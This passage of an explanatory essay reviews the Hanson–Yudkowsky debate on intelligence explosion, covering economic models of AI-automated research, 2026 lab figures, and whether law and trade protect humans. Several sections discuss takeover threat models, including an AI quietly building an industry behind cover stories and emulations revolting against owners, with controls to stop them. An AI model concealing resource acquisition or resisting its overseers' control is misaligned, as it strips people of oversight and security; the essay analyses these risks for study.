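Yudkowsky returned to the question in "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics", the technical report at the end of the ebook. He used the term "return on cognitive reinvestment" for how much more thinking a mind can do after using its thinking to improve its own hardware or algorithms. He discussed evidence including our ancestors' brains, chess programs and Moore's law. He wanted people on each side to write down the curve of returns they assumed, so that others could check it against history.

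A human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, so a larger one has to bring enough benefit to make up for the extra energy it uses. Our ancestors' brains kept getting larger for millions of years, which suggests that the extra brain kept helping them leave more surviving children. But someone slightly cleverer than their rivals may do well in a group's politics even if the extra brain adds little to what the group can invent, and inventing is what matters for an AI that improves itself.

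Chess is also hard to interpret because the returns depend on how strength is measured. Programs have gained roughly similar numbers of Elo points each time their computing power doubled. Measured in points, the returns seem to diminish steeply, since each point takes more computing power than the last. But every 200 points roughly triples a player's odds against the same opponent, so the gains multiply if strength is measured in odds. Chess results don't show which measure suits a program whose job is to write better programs.

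The chip example is closest to Shulman's equation. Yudkowsky had imagined chip engineers who run on the latest chips, an example of what he called strong recursion. If each doubling of chip speed takes 18 months of thinking at the engineers' original speed, the first doubling takes 18 months, the second takes nine because the engineers now think twice as fast, and the third takes four and a half. An endless series of these doublings would take 36 months in total.

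This assumes that every doubling needs the same amount of thought. If each needs 50% more than the one before, the first three take 18, 13.5 and about 10 months, and the whole series takes six years. If each needs twice as much, the engineers' extra speed exactly offsets the extra thought, and chips keep doubling every 18 months, as Kurzweil had told Yudkowsky to expect. If each needs more than twice as much, each doubling takes longer than the last.

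Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that industries from farming to semiconductors have needed ever more research to sustain steady growth. These are clearly diminishing returns, but they don't settle the debate in Hanson's favor, because the engineers in the example can keep up as long as each doubling of chip performance takes less than twice the work of the last. If an industry's research effort grew by 20% a year while chip performance doubled every 18 months, each doubling would need only about 31% more work than the last. The example's bigger gap is that it includes only thinking. Real engineers also wait for factories and test results, which faster thinking wouldn't speed up.

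### Easy wins go first

Hanson expected the easy improvements to run out. He had said this about both tools that improve one another and brain emulations. In the equation, r would start above 1 and then fall below it.

Some gains in AI research can happen only once. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, mentions two: removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. Cunningham and colleagues add that some parts of the process have a ceiling. If code already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, it can at most double that use. Likewise, if an AI can speed up only one of two steps that each take half of the computing, it can never make the whole process more than twice as fast.

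Hanson's argument depends on how much an AI could do before the easy improvements ran out, and his emulation scenario allowed for cutting the computing required by several orders of magnitude. A cut of three orders of magnitude would let a project run a thousand times as many emulated researchers on the same machines. Even if progress then slowed sharply, the project would have far more research capacity than it started with.

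Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, turn the idea into a formula. People and AI agents pick apples from the same tree. Agents are cheaper and faster but can't reach above a certain height λ, while people can reach everything. After people have spent x_H and agents x_A, and with picking rates r_H and r_A, the share of apples left is

λ × e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ) × e^(−r_H x_H)

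If agents can find only 60% of the possible improvements, agents working alone will always miss the other 40%, no matter how much anyone spends on them. They make faster progress than people at first and then stop. Running the same agent again adds little, because the first run has already found what that agent can find. Cunningham and Shetty thought that agents in March 2026 could improve a well-studied algorithm by as much as a professional could in about a week, although elsewhere in the same post they say about a month.

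On this view, each new AI model brings a burst of progress and then a stall, until people find more improvements it can make or a more capable model arrives. Total progress could still look smooth, because companies release models often. Each burst could also lead to the next if enough improvements were just beyond the current model's ability. Cunningham and Shetty measure an agent's ability by its time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that it completes half the time. Growth becomes explosive if each doubling of the time horizon leads to more than one doubling in the next generation. So this view doesn't rule out a foom, and much depends on how many fairly simple improvements people have missed.

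### Estimating the returns

Economists estimate r by comparing how quickly software has improved with how quickly research effort has grown. Epoch AI explains why in an article on how limits to parallel work could delay a singularity. If algorithms have improved faster than research effort has grown, the returns to research were high enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. In that case, progress should accelerate once AI does the research, because better algorithms also increase the research effort.

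The research group Forethought used this approach in 2025 to study a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress speeds up without more hardware. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) concluded that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns if AI automated AI research. A second Forethought paper, by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, simulates what would follow. It attributes half of recent AI progress to software and half to more computing power, then holds computing power fixed. In the simulation, the amount of thinking that goes into research rises in proportion to software quality.

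Both papers treat research labour as a single quantity, as Shulman did. Tadepalli objects that this assumption means enough weak researchers can match a strong one, so some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Yudkowsky had similarly complained to Hanson about economic models that add up workers and their speed.

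Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency, which is how much research an AI does with a given amount of computing, from capability, which is the share of research tasks it can do. Both have to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the project has a huge number of AI researchers waiting for people to do the remaining tasks. If only capability improves, the same AI labour is spread over more tasks.

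The tasks left to people can limit research output for a long time. In Tadepalli's model, unlimited AI labour can raise research output by at most a factor of (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ)), where α is the share of tasks that AI can do and σ measures how easily one task can make up for another. With his value of 0.61 for σ, an AI that can do half of the tasks raises output at most about sixfold, and one that can do 90% raises it at most about 370-fold.

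To estimate how fast capability grows, Tadepalli combines the growth of time horizons, which have doubled every four to seven months, with data on how long research tasks take people. He estimates returns of 3.45 on capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 on efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). An explosion requires both to be above 1, which happened in 49% of his simulations.

The second interval covers very different futures. If the returns on efficiency were the r in Shulman's equation, with the same starting values as in the table, knowledge would grow about elevenfold in five years at the low end. It would become infinite after 14 years at 1.07, and after eight months at the high end. Much of the uncertainty comes from the rate at which algorithms become more efficient, for which published estimates differ about tenfold. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the true rate would remove 45%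 of the uncertainty about an explosion, and that knowing everything else together would remove 24%.

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback is already strong enough for progress to sustain itself. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so they assume that tripling the effort triples efficiency. Tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the index, and those seven points would have to make researchers productive enough to triple the effort again. Each point would therefore have to increase research effort by about 15%.

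They estimate that the real figure has been about 9%. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers said the company's Claude models made them about four times as productive. The index had risen 16 points since February 2025, when Anthropic released its first coding agent and studies hadn't clearly shown any benefit from AI. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have required a nearly twelvefold gain.

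The answer depends heavily on the inputs, though. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithms, counting every kind of software progress, improve tenfold a year. That would lower the threshold to about 7%, and the feedback would already be strong enough. But they think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. Technical workers surveyed by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2–4% a point. The 9% figure also combines a survey about one model, Claude Mythos Preview, with the index score of another, Claude Opus 4.8.

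Two of the economists wrote in a note for METR (2026) that the calculation was "very loose" and that they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Their result doesn't contradict Tadepalli's, because they estimate how much AI helps researchers now, while he estimates where the feedback would end up if AI kept taking over research tasks at its recent pace. Both the 9% and the share of automated tasks are probably rising.

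Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model feedback through the whole economy, where research in one sector helps research in others and higher output pays for more research. In their simulation, growth becomes infinite within six years if AI automates all software research and just 5% of research elsewhere. Because this explosion needs the income and discoveries of many industries, it is closer to Hanson's picture of growth than to Yudkowsky's, in which one AI improves itself in private.

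### Waiting for experiments

A software explosion would require better thinking to make up for fixed hardware. AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models, so a project might gain a million automated researchers but lack the computers to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into the final training of its models, and the rest went into experiments.

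Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well thinking can replace experiments, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. When researchers become expensive compared with computing, a company that can easily swap one for the other should buy much more computing. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the results inconclusive. They suggest that a laboratory could give its teams random amounts of labour and computing, or more cheaply ask managers how much faster they would go with twice as much of either.

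Better algorithms may also need larger training runs to show their benefit. Cunningham and colleagues cite research finding that the efficiency of the first stage of training improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scales. If a company stopped adding hardware, its new algorithms might therefore help less than past ones did. This matters for the estimates above because they rely on years in which computing power and algorithms grew together.

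Tadepalli's 49% doesn't include any of this, since his model counts only the computing that runs AI researchers, not experiments or training. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the main reason to take software seriously despite these limits, which is that a company can put a better AI to work on research almost immediately, while new chips and data centres take years.

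### AI research by AI

In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky had only old programs such as Eurisko to argue about. Laboratories now use AI in most of their research, and some publish figures. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude had "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. The company had not found a sustained twofold speed-up.

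These two findings are more compatible than they seem. If 26% were the share of tasks that AI could do in Tadepalli's model, unlimited AI labour could raise research output only about 2.2-fold. The two shares aren't the same, but the comparison shows how AI can take over a quarter of the work without speeding up research much.

Other figures have risen faster. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It also reports that Claude made better decisions about AI research than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the models of 2025. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing used by its own coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. An OpenAI chart that Willison (2026) reproduced shows the median researcher's daily spending on AI rising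 from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August.

Most of these figures measure how much AI the laboratories use. Code output and spending would also rise if agents did a lot of work of little value. Still, companies are unlikely to use so much scarce computing for no benefit, and the 64% figure at least measures quality.

The nanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the shortest time, measures results more directly. According to Cunningham and Shetty, 77 records brought the time down from 45 minutes to 1.4. Muon, a new training method that people developed through original research, cut the time by 21% in one step. Two improvements that AI systems helped to find cut it by about 1.2% and 0.9%, by replacing slow code with faster library calls and by combining two operations on the chip.

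METR later tested six AI models on the same task. According to The Decoder, it estimated that people had needed about 16 hours of work, or about $2,500, for each 1% gain, and had spent most of that time on ideas that failed. Each model started from the March 2026 record and could spend up to $10,000 on computing, but the models made only small contributions. The test was demanding because people had already found most of the easy improvements.

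Agents have done better where people had looked less carefully. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy ran one for about two days on his own code for training a small model. About 20 of the roughly 700 changes it tried helped, and together they made training 11% faster. He said he had missed all of them when he tuned the code by hand. Most were adjusted settings, and he found the agent much weaker on open-ended ideas.

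## Whether one project could outgrow the world without trading with it

An AI that improved itself quickly would still depend on other firms for chips and electricity. Yudkowsky thought this kind of dependence had held back Engelbart's team, so a project that hoped to outgrow everyone would have to do much more of the work itself. Hanson doubted that any project could do this without falling behind those that kept trading. Most of this exchange is in their ebook.

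### Swallowing the supply chain

In "Total Nano Domination", on 27 November 2008, Yudkowsky began with a case that fit Hanson's view. People routinely use computers to design better computers, but no person, firm or country had used this to gain a lasting lead and take over the world. He asked whether nanotechnology would develop the same way.

He thought a machine that builds things from atoms would differ in one important way. It could find its parts in the matter around it and, if it could make solar cells, supply its own energy. A group that owned such machines could grow without buying much from anyone. Every improvement it made would speed up its whole production, including the steps that other teams have to leave to suppliers.

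Yudkowsky went on to criticise the simplest version of this story, in which a hundred groups are working on self-copying machines and one succeeds a week before the rest. The nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas had calculated that some such machines could spread across the Earth in two days, well within that week. But the winner would also need weapons or some other way to govern, and designing those takes a lot of engineering. Self-copying is also a matter of degree, since a factory might make 99% of its own parts and still have to buy an expensive chip. If twenty-five countries were racing and sharing some of their results, the others would be close behind the leader at every stage and would still have their nuclear missiles. Yudkowsky was willing to believe that nanotechnology would arrive this gradually, mainly because design and debugging would stay hard after manufacturing had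 become easy.

He was more worried about what might follow. In his scenario, nanotechnology has already made computers extremely fast, and one country is a day ahead of its rivals in getting brain emulations sane enough to do research. The emulations run ten thousand times faster than people, so they do more than a year of work in the first hour. Yudkowsky imagined them using that year to reach a hundred thousand times human speed, then doing eleven years of work in the next hour to reach a million times. In the other 22 hours of the lead, they would do about 2,500 years of work.

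Hanson asked whether this assumed that the team could make nearly everything on site and double its equipment in much less than a day. Yudkowsky said the team only needed enough fast computers to start with, perhaps a cubic metre of them using a megawatt of power. The scenario therefore depends less on self-sufficient factories than on having a lot of computing power ready when the last piece of software starts to work. Yudkowsky accepted that if emulation came while computers were still slow, the first team would gain no special advantage.

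Yudkowsky didn't expect events to go this way, because he thought somebody would use such computers to build an unfriendly AI first. He was arguing that races become less stable as each side does more of its own production and research. When a laboratory announces a 50% better battery today, somebody has to work out how to manufacture it, and often nobody does. If countries could rebuild their weapons around the new battery in minutes, the announcement might cause a military crisis. That seems right, but rapid rebuilding would help the followers too, since a country that stole the design could use it the same afternoon.

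### What self-sufficiency costs

Hanson replied the same day with extracts from his 1999 essay "Dreams of Autarky". Autarky means producing what one needs without trade. Hanson thought futurists expected far too much self-sufficiency, because people still picture their ideal community as a small, largely independent tribe like those our ancestors lived in. Many imagined space colonies that imported almost nothing, for example. Self-sufficient colonies in Antarctica or under the sea would be easier to build, but hardly anyone wanted those.

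Hanson thought a local takeoff was another dream of this kind. It would require a technology in which a small group could keep making progress without any advances elsewhere, and progress in that technology alone would have to be enough to overpower everyone else. He granted that small isolated groups were becoming more capable, but so were small groups that traded, and those were still far ahead.

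This argument is strong for people, who can each learn only a few trades, but weaker for a project that could run a million copies of an AI and train them in different specialties. Such a project could get many of the benefits of specialisation internally. It would still lack mines, chip factories and power stations, and it couldn't get them quickly through cleverness alone.

Yudkowsky agreed that automation would increase gradually, with human operators supervising ever larger systems. Hanson answered that automated production needn't be local, because different groups could automate different steps and send each other the parts. Yudkowsky replied that a typical computer does its own computing, even though distant specialised machines could do many tasks faster and sending data is extremely cheap. His comparison is weaker now, because people send some of their hardest computing tasks, including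 their questions to AI models, to data centres full of specialised chips.

Hanson returned to this on 2 December in "Whither Manufacturing?". In the 1970s many people expected everyone to share a few huge computers, because processing was cheaper on large machines. They overlooked the trouble of administering shared machines, and people bought personal computers instead. Hanson thought futurists had generalized too far from this one case and now imagined every home having a machine that could make anything.

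He saw no general trend towards local production. Large plants often process bulk materials more cheaply, because output grows with the volume of the equipment while the cost grows with its surface area. By that rule, a plant with eight times the capacity costs about four times as much, so each unit costs about half as much to make. Small plants save on transport and can offer more varied products. Manufacturers also rely heavily on skilled workers and often don't know exactly how they achieve their quality, which makes the work hard to automate or move.

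Hanson thought this made a secret takeover less likely, because an AI would find it harder to build the equipment it needs without anyone noticing when manufacturing is less local. Yudkowsky thought a sufficiently clever AI could invent cover stories, and that it might start by ordering custom proteins from a laboratory. Hanson was struck by how much intelligence this assumed. A week-old machine that had done nothing visible except buy a few proteins by mail would have to know how to turn them into an industry stronger than the rest of the world.

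Yudkowsky had put the delivery time for such orders at 72 hours. A week therefore allows only two complete rounds, so the AI would have to replace nearly all testing with thinking. The scenario may still be possible, but even in AI research nobody has managed to measure how far thinking can replace experiments.

In a February 2010 post about cities, Hanson described feedback in a place that depends heavily on outsiders. Making one part of a city more efficient attracts people, which increases the gains from improving the other parts. He estimated that the New York area had over 30% of the value of all land in developed countries in 2002. (The figures he cited, $5.5 trillion out of a third of $62 trillion, give about 27%.) Anyone who could make another fifty-mile square equally attractive would earn trillions. No city has used this feedback to outgrow all the others, because changes are expensive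 and people seldom know in advance which ones will help.

The example of cities shows that feedback and enormous rewards aren't enough for a takeover. It doesn't show how strong the feedback would be in an AI. An AI could test a change to its code in hours, while a city may need decades to learn whether a new railway was a good idea.

### Would improvements stay private?

Another reason Yudkowsky expected one project to grow alone was that AIs would find it hard to trade improvements. In "Permitted Possibilities and Locality", on 3 December, he argued that AI programmers could not buy ready-made knowledge and plug it in. They could get raw data, such as records of chess games, but each program had to do its own learning. Even two AIs running the same code would store what they learned about an apple in different forms. AIs with different designs would have even more trouble using each other's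 improvements, so an AI would find it easier to change its own code than to sell the change. Yudkowsky thought AIs able to get past these barriers would already be good enough at AI theory to start a takeoff.

Hanson answered three days later in "Shared AI Wins". New technologies usually begin with many incompatible designs, such as steam-powered cars, and then settle on a standard. Researchers with grand visions had little reason to make their systems compatible, but commercial developers tried much harder. He wrote that loners who start from scratch rarely beat groups that share enough standards to build on each other's work.

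The day before, Hanson had returned to his idea that competitors could own shares in each other. He illustrated it with Imperial, a board game about the First World War in which the players are bankers who lend money to nations. If another nation threatens one you control, you can fight it or buy control of it.

Hanson has turned out to be mostly right about compatibility. The laboratories mostly build on the same basic network design, so a training method that works for one is likely to help the others. One model can also learn from text that another has written, even if the two store their knowledge in completely different ways. This technique, called distillation, weakens the old objection that a company could keep an AI's code on its own server and show outsiders only the answers, because the answers are good training material.

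Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) reports that Chinese laboratories are widely believed to have made much of their recent progress through distillation, although several deny it. It also reports that Anthropic strengthened its defences in October and that companies hide their models' reasoning to make copying harder. So how quickly rivals can catch up depends partly on how hard the leader tries to stop them.

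Sharing would keep the AIs level only with each other. Yudkowsky still expected them to leave people behind, and Hanson relied on law and property to protect people from the AIs as a group.

### How growth and copying combine

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about how fast a project grows and how long its rivals need to copy it. Invented numbers can illustrate how the effect of each depends on the other.

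Suppose a project produces 1/100,000 of the world's output, a little over a billion dollars a year, and the rest of the economy doubles every 15 years. The project has to double almost 17 times to match everyone else's current output. If it doubles every month, it catches up in about 17 months. If it doubles every year, it takes about 18 years, because the rest of the world grows in the meantime.

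If rivals can copy everything the project does after a delay and then grow along the same path, the leader stays ahead of each rival by a fixed ratio of 2^(delay / doubling time).

| The leader doubles every | Lead if copying takes one month | Lead if copying takes four months | Lead if copying takes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week | 20 times | about 165,000 times | over 10¹⁵ times |
| Month | 2 times | 16 times | 4,096 times |
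| Six months | 1.12 times | 1.59 times | 4 times |
| Year | 1.06 times | 1.26 times | 2 times |

If rivals lag the leader by four months and output doubles monthly, the leader stays 16 times larger than each of them. With five rivals, it has about three-quarters of the group's output and could probably overpower all five together. If output doubles yearly and the lag is the same, the leader has about a fifth, which is hardly more than an equal share.

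Someone who expects copying to take a few months can therefore agree with either Yudkowsky or Hanson, depending on how fast they expect a project to grow. Hanson's forecast for the economy falls in the first two rows of the table, where leads stay small only if sharing is very quick.

The example simplifies a great deal. A rival that steals a method still has to find the chips to use it, and the leader may attack its rivals before they can copy anything. Starting size also matters. In December 2008 Hanson worked out that twenty insights, each making an AI twice as effective, would multiply its power by about a million, and said this was nowhere near enough for a takeover. He was thinking of an AI that started weaker than one person. A company with a billion dollars of output needs only 17 doublings to reach roughly the size of the world economy.

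### The leaders and their followers in 2026

The gaps between the leading companies are short. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests into one score. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* described this as the lead changing hands again. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new top models between 9 and 18 November. No model was best at everything, and in Anthropic's own table Gemini 4 Carbon beat Fable 5.2 on a test of automation, by 53.9% to 51.4%.

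The companies also release new products often, which gives rivals something to learn from. The Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) counted 44 models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta by 18 November, about one a month from each company.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are further behind. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best of them had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January, or eight points on its capabilities index. That is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its earlier estimate was three months and seven points. Time horizons are doubling every four to seven months, so a system four months behind could handle tasks half to two-thirds as long as the leader can. This lead is modest, closer to the slower rows of the table than to the faster ones.

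A lag of four months can hide a larger difference, though. yaroslavvb (2026) explains in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that the usual method measures the lag from the date when a closed model first reached the open model's score. By this measure, the open model GLM-5.2 was only 3.4 months behind in June, because it had matched GPT-5.4. But it scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, while the best closed model scored 60. The method doesn't measure how long open models will take to match today's best, only how old the ability is that they have just matched.

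The gap also varies by subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity in October 2026, and about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. According to an earlier finding on the same list, models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips match the frontier within a year. In August, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the newest open models could do many of the programming and agent tasks that had brought Anthropic over $65 billion in annual revenue.

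By November the gap seemed to be widening. Tom's Hardware reported estimates that Chinese models, many of which are open, could fall up to nine months behind. The best Chinese model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 65 for Fable 5.2. A recent change to the index's tests had slightly hurt the Chinese models, so not all of this gap is new. Part of the explanation is that the United States had tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies through data centres elsewhere in Asia. Zhipu, which develops the GLM models, reportedly delayed its releases because it had less access to chips.

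Some of China's strongest laboratories slow down when they lose access to foreign chips, as Hanson would expect of a group cut off from trade. But this also supports Yudkowsky, because a government can lengthen the copying delay by controlling the chip supply, so leads could last longer than they have so far.

### What the leaders buy and what they keep

The leading companies are very different from the small, secretive team of the 2008 scenario. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, compares the two largest, Anthropic and OpenAI, and reports that both scored 174 on a measure of capability in late November and had committed to pay $895 billion and $750 billion for computing. Each company needs chips and power on this scale, and investors and customers to pay for them.

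Yudkowsky had allowed for something a little like this. In December 2008 he imagined an AI that found a service with practically unlimited demand, rented huge amounts of computing power, and used only half of it to pay the bills. Today's laboratories likewise sell services and spend part of the proceeds on research, but hundreds of people and several large suppliers can see the spending, which makes it hard to grow unnoticed.

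Parekh gives Anthropic's annual revenue as $81 billion. It was a little over $65 billion in August, so it was growing at a pace that would double it in about a year. Revenue of $81 billion is roughly a fifteen-hundredth of world output, so at that pace the company would take about eleven years to match the rest of the world. Revenue overstates what the company itself produces, because much of it goes to suppliers. Sales growth is also limited, because customers can't spend more than they earn. To become larger than the rest of the economy, a company would have to use most of its output itself, and it would need its own mines and factories or machines that could build them. Hanson's argument about self-sufficiency is strongest at this stage, although a company could become extremely powerful long before reaching it.

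Public rankings also leave out models that companies do not release publicly. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.2, a version of Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, only to organisations it has verified. OpenAI restricts its strongest cybersecurity model to approved customers. Parekh writes that insiders at both companies fear what their unreleased models can do and have access to far more computing power than anyone else.

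Keeping a model private delays copying, because rivals can't learn from its answers until it is released. If a company used its best model internally for three months and rivals needed four more months after its release to catch up, the delay would be seven months. That would give the company a 128-fold lead with monthly doubling, but only a 1.5-fold lead with yearly doubling.

So far there is little evidence of anything close to monthly doubling. Anthropic hadn't found even a sustained twofold speed-up in its research by September. Outsiders would have trouble noticing a change, because the first gains would probably appear in the company's unreleased models.

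## Law, property and trade as protection in a world of machine minds

Even if no project pulls far ahead, people may have to live alongside machines that outnumber and outthink them. Hanson thought people could still live well by owning capital. Cheap machine labour would push wages down, but anyone with land, shares or other capital would earn a growing income. He expected the machines to respect that property because they would rely on the same laws to deal with each other. Yudkowsky doubted this, so he feared distributed growth among AIs as well as a local takeoff.

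### A country to retire in

Hanson gave his reasons in *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 blog post. He had just been to a workshop where about two dozen experts mostly agreed that future robots must have the right values. He asked readers to imagine having to leave their country and choose another. They would look for friends, low prices, demand for their skills and little crime, rather than study how the inhabitants answered surveys about values.

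Hanson thought that while robots' abilities are close to ours, we should want them to be productive and law-abiding. Once they are vastly more capable, we would be more like someone choosing where to retire. We would have few skills to offer, so we would mostly care that they respected our property. He also thought it important that the robots use the same law among themselves as with us.

A reader objected that if we can build robots to value obeying the law, we can presumably give them other good values too. This is a fair point, since obedience is itself a value. Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, likewise proposes building law into the machine, in a "law-first approach". Hanson relied more on self-interest. His robots would obey the law because they gained from it. This works even for machines whose values we got wrong, but only while they keep gaining.

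In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, a 2010 reply to the philosopher David Chalmers, Hanson argued that our instinctive fear of strangers explains the worry about machines with different values but doesn't justify it, because people already trade and make treaties with others very unlike themselves. Richer newcomers might outbid us for scarce things such as houses with a sea view, but that problem gets worse the more their tastes resemble ours. He took war and theft more seriously, and to prevent them he wanted people and machines to live mixed together under shared institutions, so that many alliances would include both.

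Chalmers had hoped for proof that AIs, and any AIs they built, would always have benign values. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson preferred contracts in which an older generation pays a younger one to keep particular loyalties. He thought this approach was easier and safer and had many successful precedents.

Hanson also thought modest savings could support many descendants if property rights stayed secure. His growth forecast makes this more plausible. If the economy doubled every month and a person's savings kept pace, $1,000 would become about $4 million in a year. But someone who had lived on wages and saved nothing would have no capital to grow.

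Humans might also own too much for the law to protect. In "Two Visions of Heritage", on 9 December 2008, Hanson wrote that a legal system granting most future income to a few "ancients" would not survive, because nobody would enforce it. He expected people to enforce limited rights, such as rights to land or sunlight, to keep the peace, and thought even a tiny share of such vast wealth would be plenty. Yudkowsky asked how a poor majority of AIs would throw out the old legal system, and Hanson said he would consider writing a post about it. The question matters because people own nearly everything today, so they would start with the kind of claim Hanson expected to fail.

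### What trade guarantees

Economists often answer worries about stronger competitors with the law of comparative advantage, which the Skeptic in Yudkowsky's dialogue applied to chimpanzees. Suppose an AI can make 1,000 designs or do 1,000 repairs in an hour, and a person can make one design or do ten repairs. The AI is better at both, but it gives up one design for each repair, while the person gives up only a tenth of a design.

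Suppose a person can do ten repairs or make one design in an hour, while an AI can do a thousand repairs or make a thousand designs. If they trade at half a design per repair, the person can spend the hour on ten repairs and get five designs for them, instead of making one. The AI gives up five designs for the ten repairs, when doing them itself would take the time it needs to make ten designs. Both gain, although the AI is a hundred times better at repairs and a thousand times better at designs.

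The person can get such good terms only while the AI's time is scarce. If anybody can run another copy for a dollar an hour, competition will push the price of a repair down to a tenth of a cent, and the ten repairs the person does in an hour will earn one cent. Trading is still ten times better for the person than making designs alone, but a cent an hour is not enough to live on.

Comparative advantage guarantees only that people who are free not to trade can do at least as well by trading as by living on what they own and make. Someone with a farm can go back to farming it, but someone without land or savings has nothing to fall back on. Hanson gave the example of horses, most of which could not earn their keep once cars replaced them. He didn't expect people to live on wages either, so his case depends on them owning property.

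Comparative advantage also compares trading with leaving each other alone, so it ignores theft. The LessWrong post *Might law save us from uncaring AI* begins with the simplest account of when theft pays: a stronger party takes your property if its value, minus the cost of stealing it, exceeds the value of anything you would produce with it. A very cheap and capable AI could replace you at once and use the property much better. You would both gain if you rented the property to the AI instead, but the AI would need some reason to pay rent for something it could take. The post suggests that law might protect us somewhat better than this calculation implies.

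### The Alices and the Bobs

Carl Shulman challenged the idea that Hanson's emulation economy would be peaceful in a guest post of 23 November 2008, included in the ebook by Hanson and Yudkowsky. Wages in that economy would be so low that an emulation without savings would have to keep earning to pay for its computer.

Shulman pointed out that training every copy of an emulation separately would be very wasteful. An investor would train one and copy it, and the copies would replace their untrained predecessors. In his example, one of Google's server farms runs millions of copies of a programmer named Alice, all expert in the same programming language. A new language appears, and copies of a programmer named Bob, who knows it, do the work more cheaply. The Alices then learn that Google is about to evict them, which would kill them.

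Shulman doubted that millions of capable workers would accept this. They could seek allies among other emulations that expected the same fate, and numbers, ability and access to weapons often matter more in a revolt than legal ownership. He concluded that the owners of capital, including ordinary people, would probably lose it unless they could make emulations obey. But if whole populations could be made that obedient, a government or company could use one to take over the world. Hanson's scenario therefore seemed to require a degree of control over emulations that would also make a single ruler possible.

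Hanson replied the next day in "When Life Is Cheap, Death Is Cheap". He thought hunters would have found farming immoral and farmers would have found industry immoral, but the groups that adopted each new way of life won anyway. People with ordinary personalities had accepted slavery, killing unproductive old people and vast inequality, mostly in societies that weren't totalitarian.

He also suggested ways to prevent revolts. Lenders could fit computers with tracking devices that let them disable an emulation's hardware. Companies could introduce better workers gradually and avoid keeping many copies in one place if they would become obsolete together. They could teach copies of one person several trades, so that the family of copies would outlast any one trade. They could choose people who had never rebelled, even in simulated revolts. Other copies of the same mind could own the hardware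 and shut it off.

Hanson thought that some emulations might also demand a guaranteed retirement, perhaps immortality in a cheap, slow virtual world. This would not cost much. An emulation running at a thousandth of normal speed needs about a thousandth of the processing, though just as much memory, so the processing for a million retired emulations would cost about as much as for a thousand working at normal speed. But Hanson expected societies that could avoid such guarantees without many revolts to have a substantial competitive advantage, so competition would tend to eliminate the guarantees.

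Shulman agreed that these methods could work, and had discussed two of them himself. He took them as support for his claim that the scenario needed powerful means of control. He asked what probability Hanson would give to a secret government project with a six-month lead using them to establish a single world authority. Hanson gave no figure. He replied that the power to repossess hardware and check whether job candidates had a peaceful work history was nowhere near enough to produce a totalitarian world, and that Shulman sounded as paranoid as people who feared that less online privacy would lead to an American dictatorship.

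Hanson was right that being able to switch off a rebellious worker doesn't make the other workers willing to conquer the world. Shulman's argument is stronger if the control comes from choosing or shaping what emulations want, because the same method could produce loyal soldiers. Shulman also noted that competition between many states had always prevented anyone from imposing a global policy, but that there were fewer independent powers than before.

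Shulman and Hanson then argued about whether selfish people today would choose Hanson's future if they could make a deal. Shulman thought such people would probably want to avoid it. Hanson answered that anyone able to save some capital would benefit enormously from letting emulations multiply freely. He thought the emulations themselves would rather have a chance at a short life than none.

### Races that people talk themselves into

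On 29 November Hanson complained that Yudkowsky and Shulman were describing new technology as a total war, in which each side refuses to cooperate because it expects the other to accept nothing less than total victory. Nearly every technology leaves some people behind, so people can describe any of them this way. He warned that believing the description makes it true, since "a total war exists exactly when any substantial group believes it exists." Fear of losing would then make everyone hoard discoveries and rush. He added that governments had wasted huge sums on races because they overestimated the importance of winning.

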